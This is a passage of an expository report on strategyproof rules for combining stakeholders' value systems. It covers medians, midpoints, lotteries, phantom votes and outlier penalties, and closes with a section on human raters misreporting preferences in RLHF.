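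Under the mean, strategic reporting can multiply total disagreement, measured in squared distances, by a factor that grows with the number of stakeholders. Under the median that factor is 1, provided each entry can vary between its limits independently of the others. The proof relies on Bailey and Tovey's assumption that people never lie more than is useful to them. Suppose the strategic result on some entry were above every true median. At least half the stakeholders would then be reporting that number or more, although fewer than half truly hold a position so high. At least one of them would be overstating their position and pulling the result away from what they want. They could report a little less without making themselves worse off, so under the assumption they would. Strategic reporting can therefore move the result only within the interval of true medians, where every point gives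 the same total disagreement.

The guarantee fails when the entries constrain one another. Suppose four stakeholders choose a point in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Three want (0, 0) and the fourth wants (0, 0.01). If two of them report (−1, 1) and the other two report (1, 1), the rule returns (0, 1), and the total disagreement is 3.99 instead of the 0.01 that honest reports would give. No stakeholder can fix this alone, because reporting a lower point pulls the first entry away from 0 and leaves the second at 1, which is still the value in the other three reports. The example is contrived, but weights that must add up to 1 also constrain one another, so the guarantee does not cover them. The problem disappears if the number of stakeholders is odd or ties always break to the same side, because the median is then strategyproof.

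In the experiments, many participants lied under both median rules when honesty would have served them equally well. Puppe and Rollmann note that their data do not support the assumption that people are honest whenever lying brings no gain. The conclusion still mostly holds, because participants whose ideal was above the expected result tended to report something even higher, and exaggerating on one's own side of the median does not move it.

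Such lies can do harm when people misjudge which side of the consensus they are on. In the median game of De Sinopoli and colleagues, about half the votes or more were false reports shifted away from the previous round's result. If that result was 12, a student whose true value was 11 might vote for 0 and help push the next median below 11. This may be why the median vote kept moving around instead of settling at the true median of 10.

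### Would people lie about their values?

The strongest reason to expect honest answers in a large survey is that one lie has so little effect on the consensus. When the consensus is the mean, a resident of a city of 100,000 can move it by at most 0.00001, so even a faint dislike of lying should outweigh the gain. The argument works equally well for ranking rules, where a lie would rarely change the result. It fails for the midpoint when nobody else's answer is at the ends of the scale, because the gain from lying then doesn't shrink as the city grows.

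The laboratory evidence probably overstates dishonesty. A student who votes 20 when the screen shows 14 has misstated an assigned number, and De Sinopoli and colleagues did not mention voting or parties in their instructions. Misstating one's own view of privacy or religion may feel quite different. In their data, women exaggerated less than men, which they link to research on gender differences in honesty. Students who had taken a game theory course exaggerated more.

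These reasons weaken once people know how a city will use their answers. A respondent loses nothing by exaggerating, and somebody who feels strongly may tick the end of the scale to make the point. Organisations can also give people a reason to misreport and tell them how. A campaign that persuades 1,000 people who hold 0.5 to report 1 raises the mean of 100,000 reports by 0.005, and the instruction is short enough to print on a leaflet. The same campaign would not move a median that is already below 0.5, because its members' reports are above the median either way.

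Repetition would probably matter more than the announcement. A city that publishes the consensus every year gives residents the same kind of feedback that taught students to exaggerate. *How Aggregation Functions in Mass Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes* (2025) similarly argues that showing participants the combined opinion during an online discussion can itself reward extreme answers. A designer who uses the mean could reduce this effect by collecting all reports before publishing any result.

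Laiho describes Aki Lehtinen's argument that strategic voting need not be harmful, because it lets people express how strongly they feel under rules that record only the order of their preferences. This argument is weaker for value systems, because stakeholders already report the strength of their priorities as numbers. If they exaggerate, it is no longer possible to tell from those numbers whether a preference is strong or tactical.

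No published experiment appears to have asked people for their value systems and told them which rule would combine the answers. Puppe and Rollmann's experiment comes closest, because three shares of a budget resemble weights on three values, but the experimenters assigned participants their ideals. A direct test would have to include the midpoint rule, because we can currently estimate how much people would exaggerate under an egalitarian consensus only by extrapolating from experiments that used averages.

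## What it costs to make an egalitarian consensus truthful

A designer could remove the incentive to exaggerate under the egalitarian consensus by charging stakeholders for their influence. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) note in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* that the midpoint becomes strategyproof if each stakeholder pays the distance between the consensus with their report and the consensus without it. In the European example of Lera-Leri and colleagues, the midpoint is 0.58. Without Czechia, the lowest report would be Denmark's 0.24 and the midpoint would be 0.59, so an honest Czechia pays 0.01 and ends up 0.36 from its true value of 0.22, for a total of 0.37. If it reports 0, the distance falls to 0.25 but the payment rises to 0.12, and the total is again 0.37. No report can lower the total, because the distance from 0.22 to the consensus plus the distance from the consensus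 to 0.59 is always at least 0.37.

Few cities would charge residents for holding unusual values, even to make their reports truthful. Procaccia and Tennenholtz point to ethical objections to payments in politics and legal ones in organ donation, and propose accepting a somewhat worse result instead. They require the rule to be strategyproof and measure the loss by its approximation ratio, the largest factor by which the rule's result can be worse than the best possible. A ratio of 1 means there is no loss.

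### The largest disagreement

No deterministic strategyproof rule has a ratio below 2 for the largest disagreement. The midpoint of the lowest and highest reports minimizes the largest disagreement, at half the range. Any other point between those reports is at most the full range away from everybody, so the median has a ratio of 2, and so does adopting the lowest report.

To see why nothing does better, suppose that a rule had a ratio below 2 and that two stakeholders used it.

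1. If they report 0 and 1, the result y must lie strictly between them, because either end would be twice as bad as the midpoint.
2. If they report 0 and y, the result must lie strictly between 0 and y, for the same reason.
3. A stakeholder whose true position is y can then report 1 instead and get exactly y, so the rule is manipulable.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz extend the argument to larger groups by placing everyone else at 0.5.

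A lottery can lower the ratio to 3/2. It returns the lowest and highest reports with probability 1/4 each, and the midpoint with probability 1/2. The largest disagreement is then the full range half the time and half the range otherwise, which averages to three quarters of the range, or 1.5 times the best possible.

The probabilities make the average gain from exaggerating exactly equal the average loss. If the lowest stakeholder reports 0.1 less than the truth, the midpoint moves 0.05 closer to their true position. The rule picks the midpoint half the time, so this brings the outcome 0.025 closer on average. But the lowest report is now 0.1 away from their true position instead of matching it, and the rule picks that report a quarter of the time, which moves the outcome 0.025 farther away on average. Reporting a more moderate position moves both points away from them.

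No strategyproof lottery has a ratio below 1.5. Suppose two stakeholders hold 0.3 and 0.6. Their distances from any result add up to at least 0.3, so one of them must expect a distance of at least 0.15. Suppose it is the one at 0.6. If that stakeholder reported 0.9 instead, the result would still have to be at least 0.15 from 0.6 on average, or the stakeholder would gain by lying. The midpoint of 0.3 and 0.9 is 0.6, and missing it by at least 0.15 on average raises the expected largest disagreement from 0.3 to at least 0.45, which is 1.5 times the minimum.

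This protection is weaker than the median's. In their 2021 survey, Chan and colleagues call it truthfulness in expectation, because a stakeholder may still gain from a lie in a particular draw. Czechia expects to be 0.36 from the consensus whether it honestly reports 0.22 or lies and reports 0, so it has no reason to prefer honesty, and in laboratory experiments many people lied when they lost nothing by it. If Czechia did report 0, the average largest disagreement, measured from the countries' true values, would rise from 0.54 to 0.65. Czechia would gain from this lie if it minded large distances disproportionately, because its average squared distance would fall from 0.194 to 0.173.

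### Other values of p

*Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye, 2014) shows that, on a single scale, the median's U_p distance is at worst 2^(1−1/p) times the minimum for every p in the U_p family, and that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a lower worst-case ratio. Requiring truthfulness therefore adds nothing to the minimum distance at p = 1, up to 41% at p = 2, and up to 100% at p = infinity.

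The upper limit follows from pairing the lowest stakeholder with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on. The median lies between the two members of every pair. If they are a distance D apart, the p-th powers of their distances from any point between them add up to at most D^p, and no point can bring that sum below 2(D/2)^p, which is D^p divided by 2^(p−1). Each pair's sum at the median is therefore at most 2^(p−1) times the smallest possible. Adding up the pairs and taking the p-th root gives a ratio of at most 2^(1−1/p). The worst case is a group split evenly between two positions, where the median is at one of them.

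The proof of the lower bound uses the same lie as before, because for every p above 1, any rule that beats the bound would have to choose a point strictly between two opposed stakeholders. The bound therefore applies to every arrangement of Moulin's phantom votes.

The upper limit also holds for a whole value system under the formula of Lera-Leri and colleagues if no constraint links the entries. The p-th powers then add up across entries, so the entry-by-entry median stays within the same factor.

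At p = 2, a lottery that returns the mean with probability one half and a randomly drawn stakeholder's report otherwise lowers the ratio from 1.41 to 1.21. For whole numbers p above 2, however, Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that a large family of lotteries does no better than the median in large groups. These lotteries choose, with fixed probabilities, among the individual reports, the reports at fixed positions in the order, such as the lowest or the median, and the optimal point for that p.

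In *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under L_p-norm Social Cost* (June 2026), Chan, Lin and Wang did better with a lottery outside that family. They kept the half-mean, half-random rule for every p, although the mean is optimal only at p = 2. The rule is truthful because the expected loss from a false report is at least as large as the expected gain. Among n stakeholders, shifting a report by d moves the mean by d/n, and because the rule picks the mean half the time, the expected gain is at most d/(2n). The rule picks the shifted report with probability 1/(2n), which puts the outcome d away from the stakeholder's true position, so the expected loss is d/(2n).

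They mainly study a pair of entries, with disagreement measured by straight-line distance. In the table, the ratios for the medians are exact worst cases. Those for the lottery are upper limits for large groups and any number of entries, and Chan, Lin and Wang show them to be exact only at p = 1, 2 and infinity.

| p | Median, one entry | Median of each entry, two entries | Half mean, half random stakeholder (upper limit) |
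|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Infinity | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The result in the second column settles a conjecture that Goel and Hann-Caruthers made in 2023, after they showed that no deterministic strategyproof rule that treats stakeholders alike could beat the entry-by-entry median. At p = 1, the truthful consensus is no longer always optimal, because the medians minimise the sum of the gaps in each entry rather than the sum of straight-line distances. It remains optimal under the formula of Lera-Leri and colleagues, which adds up the gaps.

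Chan, Lin and Wang also studied taking the two medians along a randomly rotated pair of axes. This lowers the ratio to about 1.27 at p = 1 but does not improve it for p ≥ 2. The method suits a map better than a value system, because a rotated axis might combine the priority of religiosity with the judgement of divorce. A stakeholder who cares more about one than the other could then gain by lying, whereas the ordinary medians remain strategyproof for that stakeholder.

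### The price in the European data

A worst case is a poor guide to any particular group. This table gives the largest disagreement under three rules for each entry in the European example, when every country reports its values honestly.

| Entry | Midpoint | Published median | Ratio of median to midpoint | Lottery with quarter, quarter and half, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority of religiosity | 0.36 | 0.44 | 1.21 | 0.54 |
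| Religiosity's judgement of adoption | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| Religiosity's judgement of divorce | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Permissiveness's judgement of adoption | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| Permissiveness's judgement of divorce | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.27 | 0.91 |

The lottery has a better worst-case guarantee than the median but does worse on every entry. Its expected largest disagreement is always 1.5 times the midpoint's, while the median's can be anywhere from 1 to 2 times the midpoint's. The lottery therefore does better only when the median is more than a quarter of the range from the midpoint. For the priority of religiosity, that threshold is 0.18, and the published median is only 0.08 from the midpoint.

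With a strategyproof tie-break, the largest disagreement on the priority of religiosity would be 0.46 if it selects the lower middle report, or 0.43 if it selects the higher one. The loss from strategyproofness is even smaller at p = 2, where replacing the mean with 0.504 raises U_2 by about 1%, compared with 41% in the worst case.

These countries are spread fairly evenly across the scale, so choosing the median instead of the midpoint increases the largest distance between the consensus and any country only a little. In the earlier example with 90 stakeholders at 0.1 and ten at 0.6, the median is 0.5 away from the minority, while the midpoint is 0.25 away from everyone. The largest distance therefore doubles, which is the maximum possible increase. People want an egalitarian rule for cases like this, where a small group is far from everyone else.

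### Phantoms placed for a minority

A designer who knows that such a minority may exist can move the phantoms. With 100 stakeholders, the tenth phantom, counting the lowest as zero, is the consensus when ten people report 1 and everybody else reports 0. It therefore fixes in advance how far ten people can pull the result. Applied to the same 90 and ten:

| Rule | Consensus | Largest disagreement |
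|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Uniform phantoms (tenth phantom at 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Tenth phantom at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All phantoms at 0.5 except the first and last | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Midpoint, if everyone is honest | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The third row comes close to the egalitarian result only because the phantom lies between the two groups. If the 90 held 0.3 instead of 0.1, the consensus would still be 0.3, and the largest disagreement would be twice as large as at the midpoint. The theorem of Feigenbaum and colleagues implies that no placement of the phantom avoids this.

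The ratio is a harsh measure on a scale with fixed ends, however, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts the same as a rise from 0.5 to 1. In absolute terms, the phantoms at 0.5 do better than the median. Their largest disagreement is at most 0.25 above the midpoint's, while the median's is 0.5 above when 99 people are at 0 and one is at 1. The drawback is that a divided group will usually get 0.5, as it does with the midpoint once everyone exaggerates.

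### Drawing a stakeholder by lot

Random dictatorship draws one stakeholder at random and adopts their whole value system. Like the draw for a single winner, it is strategyproof, whether the value systems are rankings, linked yes-or-no judgements or weights that must add up to 1. It remains strategyproof when stakeholders care only about which norm the city adopts, provided that the norm follows from the adopted value system. None of the other remedies covers all these cases.

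Random dictatorship adopts the favorite option of a stakeholder chosen at random. Gibbard proved in 1977 that when stakeholders may rank the options in any order, it is the only strategyproof lottery that treats everyone alike and never picks an option that everyone likes less than another. He also thought it left too much to chance.

Random dictatorship has a ratio of 2 − 2/n for the total disagreement among n stakeholders, even when positions lie on a network instead of a line, according to the survey by Chan and colleagues. On a single scale, the median has a ratio of 1. Among the 34 countries, random dictatorship would put religiosity first half the time, and the largest disagreement would average about 0.55. Mixing it half and half with the mean reduces this to about 0.48, still above the median's 0.44.

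A lottery treats stakeholders equally before the draw, but that does little for the person whose values are furthest from the winner's. It would be easier to defend in a system that makes thousands of small decisions and draws a new stakeholder for each, so that every value system governs its share of them. Such a system would have no stable norms, though, and the result would not be a consensus.

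### Penalties for extreme reports

Another approach is to make suspicious reports count for less. *Penalizing strategic preference manipulation in multi-agent decision making* (Yager, 2001) proposes changing the formula for the group's preference to discourage agents from misreporting to get their favourite option chosen. *Defending against strategic manipulation in uninorm-based multi-agent decision making* (2002) extends this kind of defence to a different way of combining preferences, and covers preferences reported as rankings as well as numbers.

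A more recent version comes from the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare options in pairs and say how many times better one is than the other. Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues (2023), in *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP*, show how easily a few people can change the result. In their example, six experts give the first option a score of 0.37 and the second 0.31. A dishonest organiser adds two experts who lobby for the second option, and the scores become 0.27 and 0.33.

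They propose two ways to reduce a manipulator's weight. The first gives experts less weight the further their scores are from the group's. It assumes that honest, competent experts roughly agree, so an outlier is probably dishonest or mistaken. This assumption fails for values, though it may be reasonable for engineers judging bridges. Georgia's 0.94 is an outlier but, as far as anyone knows, true. The rule also takes the most weight from the country furthest from the group, which is the one an egalitarian consensus is meant to protect.

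Under U_p, a report at distance g from the consensus pulls on it with a strength proportional to g^(p−1), so stakeholders can gain by exaggerating when p is above 1. To remove that incentive, a designer would have to divide each stakeholder's weight by g^(p−1), but every report would then pull equally hard, and the consensus would be the median instead of an egalitarian one. A smaller reduction in weight would leave some incentive to exaggerate, while a larger one would make distant reports pull less than close ones, so people with unusual values would gain influence by pretending to be moderate.

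The second method of Kułakowski and colleagues checks each expert's answers for inconsistency. An expert who says that privacy is twice as important as safety, and safety three times as important as fairness, should say that privacy is six times as important as fairness. They expect liars to make more such errors when they must answer many comparisons in random order and in little time. The method does not penalise honest experts for holding minority views, but it does penalise those who find the questions difficult. A liar can pass by inventing a set of weights and answering every question from it. With two values there is only one comparison, so there is nothing to check.

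Penalties based on a whole report create another opportunity for misreporting. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (October 2026) proves that if a rule accepts every combination of reports and gives nobody an opportunity to manipulate any single issue, even at a loss on others, the consensus on each issue can depend only on the reports about that issue. A penalty for being far from the group overall violates this requirement because it makes the consensus on one issue depend on reports about others. Somebody who cares only about religion could copy the group's average on every other entry, look moderate, and keep full weight for an exaggerated report on religion.

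### Several agreements instead of one

If no single consensus can satisfy people with very different values, a designer may be able to use several. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues let each stakeholder state a confidence bound, the furthest that an agreement may be from their own value system. Stakeholders link to others when their value systems are within both their bounds, adjust towards one another step by step, and drop links that no longer fit. Each connected group ends with its own agreement.

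In tests on 876 participants from the Dutch energy consultation, the narrowest bounds produced 45 groups, many with a single member, and wider bounds produced eight, three or one. When there were eight groups, one ranked becoming the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands as the best option and another ranked it as the worst. The European countries formed eleven groups, two groups or one, depending on the bounds. When there were two, one was mainly western and leaned towards permissiveness, and the other was mainly eastern, plus Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity. Splitting the countries into two groups cut the average distance between members' weights from 0.33 to 0.16.

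Shorter distances leave less to gain by lying, but within a group the formula rewards exaggeration more than a plain mean does. For each value, a stakeholder who reports a weight ω_i bears a penalty of

((ω − ω_i) / (1 − ω_i))²

when the group agrees on ω. As with judgements, the agreement is then an average in which each report counts in proportion to 1/(1 − ω_i)². A reported weight of 0.2 counts 1/0.64, or about 1.6, and a reported 0.6 counts 1/0.16, or 6.25, so the second pulls four times as hard. A reported 0.9 counts 100.

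The weights must also add up to 1. With two values, raising one weight therefore lowers the other by the same amount, and a stakeholder's influence on the split becomes 1/(1 − ω_i)² + 1/ω_i², so reports near 0 or 1 dominate. Suppose nine members of a group put 0.5 on privacy and a tenth member's true weight is 0.6. With honest reports, the group agrees on about 0.51. If the tenth member reports 0.82, the agreement rises to 0.60, the weight that member wants. Under a plain mean, the same lie would raise it to only 0.53.

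The confidence bounds limit such lies, since an exaggerator who moves too far from the others loses the link to them and may end up alone. But if people state their own bounds, they can misreport those too. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues derived the bounds in their tests from the distances between participants, so participants could not state false ones.

A simpler way to form two agreements is strategyproof. Procaccia and Tennenholtz studied placing two facilities on a line when each person uses the nearer one. They showed that if one facility is placed at the lowest report and the other at the highest, no group can gain by lying together. Someone in the middle can only move a facility further away by lying, and the people at the two extremes already have a facility where they want it.

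In the European example, the two agreements would be Czechia's 0.22 and Georgia's 0.94, and no country would be more than 0.36 from the nearer one. A single midpoint achieves the same largest disagreement when everyone is honest. This holds in general, because nobody between two points is further from the nearer one than half the gap. The best possible pair, 0.40 and 0.76, would halve the largest disagreement to 0.18, so this rule also has a ratio of 2 compared with the best pair. Procaccia and Tennenholtz lower the ratio to 5/3 with a lottery.

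The average distance to the nearer agreement would be 0.17, slightly less than the 0.18 from a single median. This result depends on how the countries are spread. The rule works badly for a large moderate majority, since both agreements are at the extremes. It also requires each stakeholder to live under the agreement nearer to their own values and be indifferent to the other, a condition that two districts with separate energy policies might meet but a city deciding whether to build one road cannot.

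## Strategic raters in the training of language models

The rules discussed so far combine values that stakeholders have stated. Developers of language models usually infer values instead, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees two answers to a question and picks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks an answer with score r over one with score s with probability e^r / (e^r + e^s). The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

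Raters disagree about what makes an answer good, so a reward model fitted to everybody's choices is a compromise between their values. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes this training as an implicit voting rule, which developers adopt whether or not they mean to. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, which rewards people for ranking a strong rival to their favorite last. A rater misreports by picking the answer they like less.

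### What one strategic rater can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that every answer has measurable features, such as length or politeness, and that a rater's reward from an answer is the sum of its features, weighted by how much that rater values each one. Raters want the finished model to give them as much reward as possible and do not care whether the reward model resembles their views, like residents who care only about which norm their city adopts.

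In an example with two features, answer A has feature values (0.5, 0.5) and answer B has (0.75, 0). Rater 1's true weights are (1, 0), so they value A at 0.5 and B at 0.75. The table shows the results of two published training methods if rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature by answering as if their weights were (1, −1).

| What the method maximises | Rater 2's weights | A and B, rater 1 honest | A and B, after the lie |
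|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | (0, 1) | 1.0 and 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| Reward of the worst-off rater (MaxMin-RLHF) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.375 | 0 and 0.375 |

Both methods switch from A to B, so rater 1 gains by lying. If MaxMin-RLHF can randomize between A and B, this lie gets B only four times in seven, but answering as if the weights were (0.5, −1) gets B every time. The lie works by making rater 1 look badly off under A, much as a stakeholder exaggerates under the midpoint rule.

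The harm to others can be far larger than the liar's gain. Suppose 100 raters care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.01, and one cares only about mentions of a brand, with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.99 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. Answer B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.1 on brand mentions and 0.995 on bullet points, which nobody cares about. If everyone is honest, A wins with a weighted total of 0.99 to B's 0.1. If the last rater keeps the same weight but claims to care only about bullet points, B wins by 0.995 to 0.99. The liar gains 0.1, and the other raters lose a combined 0.99.

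This example, adapted from Kleine Buening and colleagues, works only because one rater can claim as much weight as the other hundred combined. If no rater could claim a weight above 0.01, the lie would fail.

They also prove that preventing every such lie can greatly reduce the total reward. In the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total, where k is the number of raters, so with 100 raters it achieves at most 1%. The proof gives each possible answer its own feature, so that raters' weights can rank the answers in any order. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method must then be either a dictatorship or a rule that chooses between two fixed answers. A dictatorship satisfies one rater when it could have satisfied nearly all of them if the dictator's favourite answer is everybody else's last choice and the dictator's close second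 choice is everybody else's favourite.

Choosing a rater at random and adopting their favourite does no better in the worst case. If every rater has a different favourite but all share a close second choice, this method satisfies only one person, while the shared choice would have satisfied everyone.

### A learner built on medians

To avoid this loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their method works in four steps:

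1. It estimates a separate set of weights from each rater's choices.
2. It surrounds each estimate with a confidence region, the set of weights that are plausible given that rater's noisy choices.
3. It picks one point from each region and takes the median weight on each feature, and repeats this for every possible combination of points.
4. It scores each candidate model by the least favourable of these medians and chooses the model with the highest score.

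The restriction is that the model can adjust each feature independently. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of each median matters, and a rater who wants the opposite sign already has a weight on the other side of the median, so lying cannot change the sign. If the method estimated the weights without error, no rater could gain by lying.

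Without that restriction, the argument fails, as in the earlier example where one norm promoted two values together. Language model answers have similar links between their features, since an answer cannot be both very short and very thorough.

Because the method has to estimate the weights, honesty is only approximately the best strategy. Noise can make a weak liking look like a dislike, so a rater may gain a little by choosing more decisively than they feel. The upper limit on this gain halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons. The limit also depends on whether a rater's comparisons cover everything the model might do, since dishonest choices could lead training to produce any model.

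The guarantee about the quality of the result is weaker than it looks because it relies on a lemma that the median of the raters' weights approaches their mean as the group grows. This holds when opinion is symmetric but not when it is skewed. Suppose 60% of raters mildly dislike jokes, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% love them, with a weight of 1. However many raters there are, the mean is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, so the method removes jokes although including them would give a higher total reward. The results are theorems about idealised raters, and the bounds contain unspecified constants, so we cannot use them to work out how much a real rater could gain after, say, 50 comparisons.

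### Voting on each question

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* makes the same assumptions about what raters want, but leaves out the problem of estimating their weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a model by its "impact". For each question with two possible answers, they subtract one half from the model's probability of giving the first answer, then multiply the result by the difference between the answers' features. The impact is the average of these products over all the questions the model will face. Applying a rater's weights to the impact gives the rater's benefit compared with a model that answers at random. The possible impacts form a convex set, so aligning a model means choosing one point from that set.

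A rule for choosing the point is strategyproof exactly when each rater faces a menu of impacts that depends only on the other raters' reports, and the rule always selects the rater's favourite from that menu. Barberà and Peleg's proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem uses this idea. The condition covers every strategyproof rule but does not give the rules' explicit forms, and listing them explicitly is an open problem even for lotteries over a few options.

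Wojtowicz and colleagues describe one large family of strategyproof rules. Each rater's weights imply a vote on each question, and a fixed function turns the votes into the model's probability of giving each answer. An extra vote for an answer must never lower its probability, and a unanimous vote must settle the question. Since a rater's benefits add up across questions, sincere votes serve them best. Exaggerating achieves nothing because a vote records which answer a rater prefers, not how strongly. The family includes majority voting and random dictatorship, in which the model answers each question as a randomly drawn rater would.

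A single model that varies its answers can give every rater the same expected benefit as the draw, exactly in some cases and as closely as desired in others, so a developer does not have to hold the draw. The model would still answer the same question differently on different occasions.

In the worst case, random dictatorship loses almost all of the achievable benefit. To see what it loses in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues applied it to preferences estimated from four sets of real choices. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so a margin of 1 means everyone agrees.

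| What people compared | Benefit lost under random dictatorship | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Answers by language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Outcomes of trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

These losses are far smaller than the worst case. They are the losses the rule causes when people are honest, and the data don't show whether people would lie under a different rule.

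The paper also finds that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if raters always pick the answer they prefer and the training questions resemble the ones the model will face. In that case, RLHF gives every rater the same expected benefit as a model that answers each question by picking one of its raters at random and copying their choice. But if honest raters sometimes pick the answer they like less, raters benefit from exaggerating. A rater with a slight preference for A might honestly pick it 60% of the time. Always picking it benefits them, although on a question that 100 raters judge equally often, it raises A's probability by only 0.004.

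This result need not conflict with the result that RLHF works like the Borda count, because the two concern different models. Kim and colleagues consider a model that always gives the answer with the highest score, so a tiny change in the scores can replace one answer with another. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two answers with probabilities predicted from their scores. In practice, training often falls between the two, because developers penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point.

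### Limiting a group to its share

Kim and colleagues try to limit what a group can gain by lying, rather than eliminate the gain entirely. They define a group as all the raters who share a favourite answer, and assume that each group wants only to raise the probability of that answer.

The developer sees pooled comparisons and does not know how large the groups are. But raters choose their favourite answer whatever it is paired with, so a group's share of the raters cannot exceed the smallest share of votes its favourite gets in any pairing. The proposed rule gives each answer a probability proportional to this upper limit.

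In one of their examples, 30% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The table shows what happens if the 45% falsely report B, C, A.

| Answer | Borda score, honest | Borda score, after the lie | Probability under the proposed rule, honest | Probability, after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| B | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
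| C | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A model that always gives the answer with the highest Borda score switches from A to B. Under the proposed rule, B's probability rises only from 0.36 to 0.45, which equals the group's share of the raters.

The group benefits from the lie if it cares only about its favourite, B. But the lie also lowers the probability of A, its second choice, and raises that of C, its last choice. If these raters value C at 0 and B at 1, the lie makes them worse off whenever they value A above about 0.64.

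The paper turns this limit into an axiom, population-bounded manipulability. It requires that the probability a group can get for its favourite by lying be at most a linear function of the group's true share, and reach 1 only if the group includes everyone. The proposed rule satisfies the axiom with a limit of (w + 1)/2, where w is the group's true share. This is weak protection against small groups, because a group with 10% of the raters could in principle reach 55%. The limit is tighter when the favourite is unpopular with everyone else. If the favourite gets 30% of the votes in its worst pairing, the same group can reach at most 25%.

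Kim and colleagues also simulated lies using 1,297 people's real rankings of 20 films. A group's best lie raised the probability of its favourite film by 0.061 on average under RLHF. The gain was 0.012 under Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in a majority of comparisons, and 0.0009 under a version of their rule that leans slightly towards popular films.

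Their rule recommends less popular films in return. The basic version's choices beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, while RLHF's choices did so in 78%. They also trained a small language model with their method, but did not test whether groups could manipulate it.

### Guaranteeing a minimum for every rater

MaxMin-RLHF protects the worst-off rater by maximising their reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a milder method, which maximises total benefit while keeping each rater's benefit above a floor. The floor might be, for example, the benefit a rater would get from a model that answers at random. The method gives extra weight to raters who would otherwise fall below the floor.

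They did not test this method against misreporting, but it is easy to construct a case in which a rater gains by lying. Suppose a model faces two questions, each with possible answers A and B. Nine raters gain 1 if the model answers A rather than B on question 1, and lose 0.2 if it does so on question 2. A tenth rater loses 1 from answer A on question 1 and gains 1 from answer A on question 2. If everyone is honest, the model answers A to both questions. Compared with random answers, the nine gain 0.4 each and the tenth neither gains nor loses, which puts the tenth exactly at the floor.

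If the tenth rater claims to lose 2 on question 1, the model can answer A to that question at most 75% of the time without breaking the floor. The tenth rater's true benefit rises from 0 to 0.25, and everyone else's falls from 0.4 to 0.15. In the data on language model answers, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss from imposing a floor comes from a small number of raters whose floors are binding. Those raters have unusual influence over the model, so their false reports could do the most damage.

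Researchers could test such methods with a technique from auction design that An and Du describe. When researchers train a neural network to run an auction, they search for the false bid that would benefit a bidder most and penalise the network for the bidder's gain. A weak search underestimates this gain and makes the auction look safer than it is, so a test of training methods would also need to search thoroughly for lies.

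### What is known about real raters

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given real raters a stake in a model's behaviour and measured how honestly they compared answers. Research on real raters has instead focused on whether their answers express preferences at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often do not, because people answer without holding an opinion or make one up on the spot from the context. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

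These shifts come from noise, but they would make lying hard to detect. Removing inconsistent raters would also increase the influence of a liar who answers consistently, because fewer raters would remain.

Developers also make other choices that affect how much a rater can achieve by lying. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists several, including whether to check raters against the developer's own answers, whether to remove raters who give too many unexpected answers, and whether to preserve disagreement or average it out. According to the paper, developers make these choices in strikingly different ways and often do not explain them. Checking raters' answers can catch a rater who lies often, but it has the same drawback as other penalties for outliers. Raters who do not know how a developer combines their answers will find it harder to choose a useful lie.

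### What carries over to stated value systems

The clearest lesson for stated value systems is that methods that protect the worst-off reward people for appearing worse off than they are, whether people compare answers or write down numbers. The remedy of voting on each question also applies to value systems, because it is the same as letting residents' value systems vote on each of a city's unconnected decisions.

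The proof that a strategyproof method can lose nearly all of the achievable reward does not carry over to a priority on a single scale. The proof assumes that raters may rank the possible results in any order, but distance-based preferences on such a scale rule out some orders. The proportional rule is also hard to apply, because it needs each group to have one favourite among a short list of results. Value systems with many numerical entries are rarely identical, so nearly every stakeholder would be a group of one.

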